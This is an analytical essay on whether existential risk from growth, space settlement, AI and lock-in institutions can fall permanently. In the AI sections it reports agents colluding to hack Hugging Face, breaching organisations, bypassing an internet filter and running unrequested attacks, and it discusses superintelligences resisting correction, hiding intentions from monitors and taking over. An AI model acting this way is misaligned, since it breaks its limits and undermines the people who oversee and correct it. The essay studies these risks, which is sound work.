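Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, replace the earlier model with one in which technology drives the risk. Philip Trammell is an economist at Oxford. Here A is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of it and sacrifice the rest for safety, for instance by banning a dangerous production process or paying to detect pandemics. The risk is

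δ<sub>t</sub> = δ̄A<sub>t</sub><sup>α</sup>x<sub>t</sub><sup>β</sup>,

where δ̄, α and β are constants, with new values.

If x stays the same, better technology always raises the risk. People can still lower the risk by using their gains from technology for safety. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep their consumption where it was, x falls by half. The better technology multiplies the risk by two and the lower x multiplies it by a quarter, so overall the risk halves.

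This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise people cannot reduce the risk while keeping their present standard of living, and they can avoid a catastrophe only if consumption falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It answers his complaint about consumption, but it simply assumes that safety technology does not create too much new danger. If that assumption is wrong, β may not be greater than α.

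The size of the sacrifice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1.5, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar to about a third. In this model, humanity can survive over the very long run only if γ is greater than 1. Consumption can then improve life only up to a limit, and people near that limit will give up a growing share of their potential consumption for safety. If γ is below 1, even the best policy leaves a constant level of risk, and a catastrophe eventually happens.

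Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a simulation that begins in 1949, about when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year, γ is 1.5, and today's risk is 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century. The risk begins to fall around 2049, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely, counting from today, is about 65%. They chose the settings partly to make the risk peak around then, so the date is not a forecast. In the simulation, society sacrifices nothing for safety until the risk peaks, which they accept is an unappealing feature of such a simple model.

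In the long run, the simulated risk falls by 0.4% a year, or about a third per century. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes almost six centuries and a 200-fold fall about 13. If the risk starts at 20% per century and shrinks by a third every century, humanity has about a 53% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Halving this century's risk would raise that chance to about 59%. Thorstad's formula instead keeps the risk at its full level until the dangerous period ends, and at a constant 20% per century, humanity would have only a 5% chance of surviving 13 centuries.

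Given enough time, growth could therefore lower the risk by any amount, but how fast the risk falls depends heavily on γ. If γ is 2, the risk halves every century. If γ is 1.1, it falls by only about 9% a century, and if it starts at 20% a century, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of surviving in the long run. Macroeconomists estimate γ from people's choices about how much to spend, save and work, but nobody has observed a society deciding how much consumption to give up to avoid extinction.

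Technology also has to keep improving. A 200-fold fall in risk takes 13 centuries of 2% annual growth, which would multiply the level of technology more than 300 billion times. Thorstad doubts that the value of human life can grow exponentially without end, and the same doubt applies to technology. If growth stopped, risk would stay at the level it had reached. If technology instead grew as a power of time, t<sup>k</sup>, the simulation's settings would require k to be greater than 5.

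A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* drew the opposite conclusion about a halt, arguing that if growth stopped for a thousand years, nobody would be inventing new dangers and the risk should drop almost to zero. This holds if the danger comes from introducing technologies rather than from having them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also model this kind of risk by letting it depend on the speed of progress. They find that the risk can still rise and then fall as people get richer, but speeding up progress may make survival more or less likely. In their revised abstract (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025, *Existential Risk and Growth*), they add that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists.

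The objection about bad policy remains largely unanswered. The decision-maker in the model makes large sacrifices even though it discounts later benefits at 2% a year, so it does not have to care much about the distant future. This answers part of Thorstad's worry about politicians' short horizons. But the decision-maker also acts for the whole world and counts the benefit to everybody. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their results could weaken or reverse if policy is not optimal, and they cite Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who think actual policy is far from optimal.

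Growth gives people the means to become safe, but whether they use them in time depends on how they govern themselves. Suppose governments give survival only a twentieth of its proper weight, as they might if each counted only the benefit to its own 5% of the world's population. A rough calculation with the simulation's settings suggests that serious precautions would then begin about a century later, the risk would climb above 1% a year, and the chance of surviving indefinitely would fall from 65% to less than 5%.

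### Wisdom and institutions

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. "If we continue to accumulate only power and not wisdom," he wrote, "we will surely destroy ourselves." On this view, the dangerous period ends when wisdom catches up.

Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over the century as prejudice declines and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord places his hope in humanity as a whole, which he compares to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have qualities that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person did not.

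Thorstad complains that these arguments give few details. It is reasonable to hope that people will reason better and take existential risk more seriously, but those trends are modest and familiar, unlike a fall in risk of a hundredfold or more. He asks what particular virtues could achieve. If all countries acted as one, they would weigh a catastrophe's effects on everybody, not just their own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's population would then count only 20 times as many people, so reducing the risk would become at most 20 times as important to it. For China and India, which each have over 15%, the factor would be below seven.

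Thorstad also doubts that greater patience would lower risk enough. Governments can appoint commissioners or set up citizens' assemblies to represent future generations, and such reforms have done some good on climate change. But people would have to make great sacrifices for descendants in the far future, and he expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are. He allows that some virtue, or a combination of several, might be enough, but he has not seen a detailed argument for this.

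His twentyfold limit applies to how much a government cares about the risk, not how far the risk falls, but the growth model can convert one into the other. At the simulation's settings, if decision-makers value survival 20 times as much, the risk falls by a factor of about 11 once they have begun to take precautions. Unity might therefore bring a 20% risk down to just under 2%. Lowering the annual discount rate from 2% to 0.1%, one way to describe greater patience, would eventually have about the same effect.

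Together these changes would lower the risk about 120-fold, from 20% to 0.17%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth nearly 10v if that fall came after two dangerous centuries, but about 1.7v if it took ten. So wisdom could lower risk around a hundredfold, but only if humanity quickly made two very large political changes and spending on safety continued to reduce risk as much as the model assumes.

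The changes would also have to last. A later risk of 0.1% per century gives humanity an expected future of about 100,000 years, and no government has lasted even a tenth that long. If there were a 1% chance each century that people permanently lost their prudence and the risk returned to 20%, the value of the safe future would drop from 999v to less than 100v. A wise generation would have to pass on its wisdom very reliably, or use it to build protections that would still work if later generations were less wise.

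### Settling space

Settlements on other planets might provide that kind of protection. As long as everyone lives on Earth, one disaster can kill them all. Sagan concluded that "every surviving civilization is obliged to become spacefaring", and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gives the same reason for wanting to settle Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that humanity cannot survive in the long run any other way.

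The share of disasters that can reach every settlement limits how far adding settlements can lower the risk to humanity. Suppose there are ten settlements, and each has a 20% chance of being destroyed in a given century. If disasters strike each settlement independently, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is about 1 in 10 million, and the survivors could rebuild the ones that were lost. But if one disaster in a hundred reaches every settlement, the risk to humanity stays at 0.2% a century or more, however many settlements there are.

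Natural disasters hardly spread between planets. A supervolcano on Earth would not affect Mars, and large asteroids are very unlikely to hit both planets in quick succession. But natural disasters account for very little of the risk. Ord puts them at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all causes, so eliminating them entirely would lower the total from about 16.67% to 16.66%.

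He attributes much of the rest to engineered diseases and misaligned AI, against which distance offers less protection. Unlike an asteroid, an AI system trying to eliminate humanity could look for survivors, and it could send copies of itself to Mars by radio within minutes. A disease could travel with passengers or cargo, or its designer could send it deliberately. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine could take over the whole Earth and then fail to deal with a few Martian colonists.

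Quarantine might keep some diseases from reaching space settlements, and a self-sufficient colony might survive a war that destroyed the Earth. If settlements escaped half of all man-made catastrophes, a generous assumption for the next few centuries, the risk would fall by half. Thorstad notes that some researchers expect expansion into space to increase the danger by causing military conflict.

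Distances between stars offer much better protection. Nothing travels faster than light, so a civilisation spread over many light years might have years to prepare before a catastrophe reached its other settlements. Thorstad answers that humanity will not spread that far for many millennia, which is too late for a pessimist who needs the dangerous period to be short.

In his formula, the delay greatly reduces the value of cutting risk now, but a large value can remain. Suppose that interstellar settlement lowered the risk to 1 in 10 million per century. If humanity first had to survive 20 centuries at 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would still be worth about 2,900v. If it had to survive 50, the figure would be 3.7v. Interstellar settlement could therefore lower risk a millionfold or more, but at the 20% risk per century that pessimists assume, humanity has about a 1% chance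 of surviving 20 centuries and almost no chance of surviving 50.

Settlements nearer Earth would matter more if something else had already removed the man-made dangers. Only natural risk would then remain, which Ord estimates at one in 10,000 per century. In the bottom row of Thorstad's table, which assumes that level of risk, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth at most 160v. To raise that value much further, humanity would also have to protect itself against asteroids and supervolcanoes, and a self-sufficient colony on Mars could help with both.

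## Is AI a danger faced once or a danger that recurs?

Ord estimates that AI is the largest single source of existential risk this century. A Rethink Priorities report on the time of perils cites his figures of roughly 10% for AI that does not do what people want, and roughly 3% each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made dangers. How far total risk falls later therefore depends heavily on whether the danger from AI ends once the first very powerful systems exist or returns with each new one.

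### One chance to get it right

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains an early version of the view that AI is a danger faced once. A superintelligence is an AI far better than people at almost every kind of thinking. Bostrom argued that humanity would probably get only one chance to build one safely, because a hostile superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the same argument more forcefully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist attempts to change its goals, so engineers can watch it fail and try again. In the second, according to a passage Adler quotes in his review, a superintelligence "must never try to kill us, because it would succeed". Engineers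 would then have to rely on methods they could test only in the first period.

A reader's comment under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) quotes an example from the book's online supplement of why the tests may mislead. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you first try him out as mock dictator of your town. Bob may behave well there only because the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away. An AI with no chance of winning has a similar reason to behave well.

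Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal. Critics often reply that developers will learn from smaller failures and repair what goes wrong. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky answers that an error can disable the means of correcting it. His example is Viking 1, an American probe that landed on Mars and could receive software updates by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction.

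He also compares the problem to a war. France could survive the loss of many soldiers in 1940, but it could not restart the war after losing it. Developers might likewise recover from many small failures and still get only one chance to avoid the large one.

Much of the dispute is about how much developers can learn before an AI is able to take over. In the discussion under *A non-review*, an alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI reliably pursue what its developers or users intend) argues that developers will release a long series of models, each somewhat more capable, and give them jobs that grow from minutes of work to months, so there won't be a single day on which everything is tested. If the models were acquiring goals of their own, the researcher would expect failures of growing size well before any model could overpower humanity. The researcher would be very surprised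 by a model that hid its intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Another participant answers that monitoring gets its only real test when an AI is able to take over, however many times people have improved the monitoring before then.

Both could be right, since developers might learn a great deal and still not learn enough. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares leave this question open, along with how hard alignment is and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

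### Why passing the first test may not be enough

Having only one chance means that failure is permanent, but not necessarily that success is. Yudkowsky and Soares's own requirement, that a superintelligence must *never* try to kill us, has to be met indefinitely.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that even if humanity gets the first critical try right, somebody may then build a more powerful AI that could also take over. A commenter on *Irretrievability* imagines a series of three asteroids. Humanity sees the first one ten years in advance and stops it with nuclear weapons. The second is similar but comes with six months' warning, and the third is so big that all the nuclear weapons in the world could not stop it. Humanity has only one chance with each asteroid, but it has to survive all three.

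Another commenter there says that if each new generation of AI carries an independent risk, humanity can hope to survive indefinitely only if that risk falls faster than 1/n, where n is the generation number. The table shows the chance of survival when the first generation carries a 10% risk.

| Risk from each generation | After 10 generations | After 1,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 35% | effectively nil | effectively nil |
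| Falls as 1/n (10%, 5%, 3.3% …) | 74% | 47% | 24% |
| Falls as 1/n<sup>2</sup> (10%, 2.5%, 1.1% …) | 85% | 84% | 84% |

In the bottom row, nearly all the danger comes from the first few generations, so AI is practically a one-off risk even though people never stop building new systems. In the middle row, the risk also keeps falling, but a catastrophe eventually happens. The two views therefore disagree largely about how quickly the risk falls from one generation to the next.

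The risks from successive generations of AI may not be independent. Suppose every generation carries the same risk of catastrophe, which is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. After ten generations without a catastrophe, the chance that the risk is 20% has dropped from a half to about a tenth, and people could reasonably feel much safer. But that inference fails if the eleventh generation can do something that none of the first ten could. Whether the same safety techniques would still work on it is a further technical question.

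The one-off view is therefore right only if something keeps later dangerous systems from appearing or doing harm. Aligned AI might police those systems, or governments might stop anyone from building them.

Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be a first critical try. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying to. One AI might have this advantage alone, or several might have it if they worked together. Many AIs might also seek power without coordinating, until people had none left. Timing matters a lot in that last case. People have time to deal with one AI that escapes from its developers if the next escapes in a different country six months later, but they may not if the escapes are only days apart.

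Carlsmith thinks we should try to prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. But resisting a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender. Power would then pass to AI systems as a group, and if development continues, he thinks some set of them will likely be able to take over eventually by coordinating. Cutting off their means of coordinating may work for AI that is only somewhat superhuman, but he doubts it would work for much more capable systems.

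If this strategy succeeded, AI would become a recurring risk. Humanity's safety would depend on a balance of power that people would have to maintain for as long as powerful AI agents existed.

### More developers and more attempts

Even if the first company to build a superhuman AI aligns it perfectly, other developers will follow, and some may be less careful. Alignment also doesn't prevent misuse, since an obedient AI would help a terrorist group or a dictator as readily as anyone else.

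Nuclear weapons have not spread widely, partly because governments tightly restrict the materials and knowledge needed to build them. Rethink Priorities suggests that governments might restrict AI in a similar way, but warns that the falling cost of computing power could make the restrictions useless. For example, if the cost of training a system with given abilities halved every year, a $1 billion system would cost about $1 million in ten years. A rule that allowed only a handful of companies to train such a system would then have to stop thousands of others that could afford it.

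Some of this spread has already happened through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research firm Artificial Analysis combines many test results into a single index. Its September 2026 page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives that closed model, then the leader, a score of 58. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reported that month that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, put its new open-weight model at 46.3.

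Open models are clearly behind the best closed ones, but a lead only delays less careful developers from reaching a dangerous level of ability. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can reliably recall it. A lead therefore protects humanity permanently only if somebody uses the time to build defences that will still work when those developers catch up.

If the danger recurs, each generation also has to persuade the next one to keep up its precautions, though it cannot monitor or punish the generations that come after it. Thorstad calls this an intergenerational coordination problem. In his example, humanity aims for an average risk of one in a million per century but runs a risk of one in ten this century. At least 100,000 later generations would have to bring their risk down to zero to make up for it.

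### Losing control slowly

People might also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, largely because they need human work to function. As AI takes over that work, these systems may stop serving people.

A person who wants a cup of coffee can get one because growers, drivers and baristas want her money. She has money mainly because somebody pays her to work. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Companies therefore have to give people much of what they want, whether or not the companies care about them.

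If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human workers or managers would lose business to companies that did not. People would have less reason to learn skills that AI was about to replace, which would speed up the change. Income would go to whoever owned the AI systems, or to the systems themselves if they controlled property, and companies would produce more of whatever those recipients bought.

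States similarly depend on their citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, and had automated its police and army, would need its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but the government could ignore the voters with little consequence.

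Culture could change in the same direction. An ideology that harms its followers has so far needed enough living followers to keep it going. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, that limit would disappear.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to stop. Voters might demand laws to protect human jobs, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers could spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide where society is going. In the more extreme one, people can no longer afford to live because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe.

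Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to prevent it. The pressure to replace people with AI would also last for as long as AI worked more cheaply than they did. A country that protected its citizens' influence one year would face the same pressure the next, with competitors that had already given in to it. The danger therefore recurs until people either lose their influence for good or find a way to secure it permanently. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

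Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they consider only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money. In the same way, people who expected AI to make them powerless might organise against it long before it could. Jedlička thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from such reactions.

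This criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist. They answer that the pressures on economies, states and cultures would weaken the resistance. We can't tell from history whether the pressures or the resistance would be stronger, because no society has ever been able to do without its workers. If Jedlička is right, the process might stop or reverse several times, and people would have to keep defending their influence. Open conflict over AI could bring its own dangers, including war.

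### The agent incidents of 2026

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, caused several serious security incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

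At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

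These incidents are good evidence that failures can recur. They involved two developers and several models, and the September incident happened two months after the attack on Hugging Face. They also fit the alignment researcher's prediction that people would see failures before a catastrophe. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, so developers sometimes act on the failures they see. It is less clear whether they fix the underlying problem, and another participant in the same discussion complained that they patch each failure separately without fixing its cause.

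A test by the UK's AI Security Institute fits the view that each generation of models needs aligning afresh. The institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the company's safeguards against hacking switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Part of the increase may only mean that Astra is better at finishing the attacks it starts.

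The incidents are much weaker evidence about existential risk. None of the agents could have overpowered humanity, so all the evidence comes from what Yudkowsky and Soares would call the period before. An agent that breaks rules to learn about its test score might or might not try to take over the world if it could. We also cannot work out the frequency of extinction from the frequency of break-ins.

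In a forecasting tournament cited by Rethink Priorities, experts and people with strong prediction records judged extinction from AI to be ten to a hundred times less likely than a catastrophe from AI. If they were right, humanity would probably survive the first AI catastrophe and could learn from it. But nobody has observed either event, and Yudkowsky would reply that a capable AI has no reason to reveal itself with a smaller attack first.

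### If AI stops being dangerous and other things do not

Even if the one-off view is correct and AI can cause an existential catastrophe only in this century, the value of getting through the century depends on background risk. Ignoring that risk is one of the three mistakes Thorstad identifies.

Let r<sub>o</sub> be the risk per century from everything except AI, and suppose it never changes. As in the Simple Model, surviving this century is then worth v/r<sub>o</sub>. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of surviving it by 0.01, if we assume that AI and other catastrophes never strike in the same century (Thorstad makes the same simplification for biological risk). The work is therefore worth

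0.01 × v/r<sub>o</sub>.

Now suppose AI carries a 10% risk in every century, and safety work lowers that risk by one percentage point in this century only. The total risk in each later century is then r<sub>o</sub> plus 10%, so the work is worth 0.01v/(r<sub>o</sub> + 0.1). The table compares the two cases.

| Other risk per century | AI risk ends after this century | AI risk stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
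| 20% | 0.05v | 0.03v |
| 7% | 0.14v | 0.06v |
| 1% | 1v | 0.09v |
| 0.1% | 10v | 0.10v |
| 0.01% | 100v | 0.10v |

Subtracting Ord's 10% for AI from his total risk of one in six leaves about 7%. If that remaining risk lasted forever, it would hardly matter whether AI was a one-off danger or a recurring one, because humanity would soon meet some other catastrophe. If the remaining risk were 0.01%, the same difference would change the value of AI safety work a thousandfold.

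In ordinary speech, AI can count as a one-off danger even if some of the risk remains, but a small remaining risk makes a large difference here. If AI risk fell from 10% to 1% a century and stayed there, the 100v in the bottom row would drop to about 1v. The value of ending most AI risk is limited by the largest risk that remains, which could be AI itself.

The long-run level of other risks matters much more than today's level. Suppose the other risks stay at 7% for this century and the next two, then fall to 0.01%. Removing one percentage point of AI risk is worth about 86v, not far below the 100v it would be worth if the other risks were already at 0.01%. People who take the one-off view can therefore accept that the world is dangerous now, if they have reason to expect the other dangers to end fairly soon.

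The two kinds of risk may also be hard to separate. If widely available AI makes it easier to design a deadly disease, r<sub>o</sub> will be higher after humanity survives the first superintelligence than it was before. An AI that is very good at detecting new diseases could lower r<sub>o</sub>.

### Evidence that would favour each view

If serious failures fell steadily from one generation of models to the next on the same tests, that would support the one-off view. The evidence would be stronger if the newer models were more capable and developers had not simply trained them to pass those tests. The number of agents in use also matters. If each agent became ten times less likely to fail seriously but people ran a hundred times as many, there would still be ten times as many serious failures.

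The one-off view would also be more plausible if leading developers moved further ahead of everyone else, or if governments could reliably detect and stop the training of dangerous systems. Less careful developers would then have fewer chances to repeat a risk the leaders had survived.

New kinds of failure in each generation of models would support the view that the danger recurs, especially if fixes that worked on one model kept failing on the next. So would open-weight models reaching dangerous levels of ability soon after closed ones, before anyone had prepared defences. The signs of gradual disempowerment would be a lasting fall in labour's share of income and governments becoming less responsive to voters as they depend less on voters' work and taxes.

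A failed takeover attempt would be the most informative event. If governments responded by permanently preventing anyone from building AI systems capable of such an attempt, AI might prove to be a danger humanity faced only once. One commenter on *Irretrievability* is very sceptical that a failed attempt would lead to lasting prevention. Without it, people would soon be taking the same risk again.

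## Could aligned AI keep the risk of catastrophe low for good?

Aligned AI might watch for hostile AI systems built later and stop them from causing a catastrophe. It might also watch for engineered diseases and preparations for war. Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis in *High risk, low reward* is incomplete because it doesn't address this possibility.

The argument goes back to Bostrom, who suggested in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence might create a "singleton", a single decision-making body with no rivals in the world. Many existential risks come from rivalry. Countries build weapons because other countries might, and companies neglect safety because a competitor might release its product first. A singleton would have no such reason to take risks, and it could stop anyone else from taking them.

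A commenter on Thorstad's EA Forum post makes a broader version of this argument, giving seven reasons why the risk might approach zero within a few centuries. Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters.

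The commenter thinks that humanity is more than 50% likely to reach such a state, and that an even chance is nearly as good as certainty. Thorstad's formula supports the second point. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 160v if the risk is sure to fall to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries. If there is only an even chance of that, and the risk otherwise never falls, the same cut is still worth about 80v.

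Aligned AI would have an advantage over hostile AI mainly because it was established first. A hostile system released into today's world could find plenty of computers to copy itself onto, as well as unused energy and materials. If aligned systems already ran most of the world's computers and industry, a new hostile system would be heavily outnumbered and have few resources left to grow with.

### How an institution could last for millions of years

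Thorstad doubts that an institution founded today could still be reducing risk millions of years from now. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AGI could make that possible. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that, with such AI, an institution could pursue almost any goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

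The institution would need an exact record of its goals. Written rules are a poor record because they don't cover situations their writers never imagined. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought of a new technology. The founders of an AI-run institution could instead discuss with an artificial mind how their goals apply to many difficult cases, then store the entire mind. Later generations could switch it on and ask how those goals apply to new situations.

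A stored mind is a long string of digital data, and errors accumulate in data over time. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and use the majority value for each bit. Suppose each copy of a given bit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, after which a machine compares the copies and repairs any that disagree. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 years. With 11, the chance of losing the bit within a million years is about 1 in 2,300, and each further pair of copies lowers that chance more than 25-fold.

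This works only if the errors are independent. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would also have to keep copies on different continents. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

The institution also has to act on its goals. Existing institutions depend on people, who want status, safety and other things for themselves. An AI-run institution could give every essential job, from generating electricity to commanding troops, to AI systems that shared its goals. This would first require solving the alignment problem, but Finnveden and colleagues think an easier version would be enough. The systems would need only to match human abilities. They could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid cheaper, less reliable ones. Their values could differ a little from the founders', as long as they prevented every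 flagrant breach of rules such as a ban on nuclear weapons.

AI systems that work in the world have to learn, and learning might change their goals. To guard against this, the institution would regularly reset its systems to versions it had already tested. A system that needed long experience, such as one doing research, would work under the supervision of copies that had spent much less time on the problem. For an important decision, the institution would start up several copies of the original mind and give each one the facts in a different order. If their answers depended on the order, that would suggest a problem.

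Foreign armies and revolts have brought down many states, and new leaders have often changed those that survived. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war. A worldwide institution would have no foreign enemies, its AI leaders would not die, and its army would not change sides. An asteroid or a supervolcano would also harm it less than it would harm us, since machines need no crops and could run on nuclear power while dust blocked the sun. Ending ageing might matter less than people expect. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if ageing ended.

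They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop changing. Lasting for billions or trillions of years would mean travelling to other stars and perhaps meeting aliens, who might be stronger. Leaving aliens out, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are confident that a society could store its goals and defend itself against disruption, but less sure about alignment and drift.

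These are claims about what is possible. Finnveden and colleagues do not predict that anyone will build such an institution, or that anyone could do so as soon as AGI exists. A long-lasting institution also would not necessarily protect humanity. One run entirely by machines could survive a pandemic that killed every human, and it would prevent the pandemic only if human survival were among its goals.

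### Constitutions, treaties and other ways to make values last

In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill applies this mechanism to a constitution. The world's dominant power would align an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and design all military and police robots to obey the constitution and the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors had not drifted. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means.

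Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way. Each would need proof that the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty, which would require far better methods of reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. With such methods, the treaty could end some of the rivalry that worried Bostrom, because neither government could break it after changing its mind.

None of this would have to be permanent from the start. A government might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even a fairly unreliable government could last a very long time this way. If it had a 5% chance of falling in each period, and each period were twice as long as the one before, it would have a 42% chance of surviving the first 17 periods, which add up to 1.3 million years. If it instead had a 5% chance of falling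 every decade, it would probably be gone within 140 years. The result depends on the doubling, which MacAskill argues for but doesn't support with data.

Values could also last without an AI-enforced constitution. Rulers might live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital copies. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might choose the values of the next generation, or alter their own minds so that they could never doubt their religion or their party. New inventions have destabilized many governments, but that would stop once almost nothing was left to discover.

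MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. About two thirds would remain after 2100. He attributes most of the fall to events other than human extinction or an AI takeover, so by his estimate those two dangers together account for less than a sixth of the present variance. These figures are his personal judgement, not the result of a model.

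### How capable would the protector have to be?

Bostrom's version of the argument is strongest if one AI gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. He thought this might happen because an AI able to improve itself could do so faster and faster. In one of his models, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after almost 18 months, and approaches infinity a few days later. The idea that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people is called the singularity hypothesis. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of this hypothesis have not justified growth anything like this.

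He points out that good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. The American drug regulator approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single slow step can also limit the speed of the whole process. If engineers make nine tenths of a program's work instantaneous but cannot speed up the last tenth, the program runs only ten times faster.

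Computer chips are also approaching physical limits, and more computing power does not bring equally large gains in ability. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks, exponential growth in computing power led only to linear improvement.

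These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively for long. They are weaker reasons to doubt that AI will pass human ability by a wide margin, since growth might slow only after that happens. Thorstad's hardware figures also end in 2022. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to philosophers who criticise the hypothesis, treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety.

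The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, because large numbers of human-level systems would be enough. Slow progress would mainly affect the timing and the politics. Several countries might reach AGI at about the same time, so that none dominated the others. If the protector took five dangerous centuries to arrive instead of two, the 160v in the earlier example would fall to 82v.

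However, human-level guards might not be enough forever. If somebody outside the institution built a much more capable AI, the guards might not understand what it was doing. The institution would then have to either prevent everyone from building better systems or keep improving its own, which would give their goals more chances to change.

### Could an attacker get past it?

Even if aligned AI stops almost every attempt to cause an existential catastrophe, the remaining risk may be too high. Suppose people or hostile AI systems make 1,000 serious attempts per century, and aligned AI has a 99.9% chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% per century. To lower that risk to 0.01%, aligned AI would have to stop all but one attempt in 10 million.

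Noticing attacks may be less difficult than it sounds, because attackers usually need to take several steps before they can cause serious harm, such as obtaining materials, building a laboratory and testing a weapon. If an attack took seven steps and the guards had a 90% chance of noticing each one, only one attack in 10 million would go completely unnoticed.

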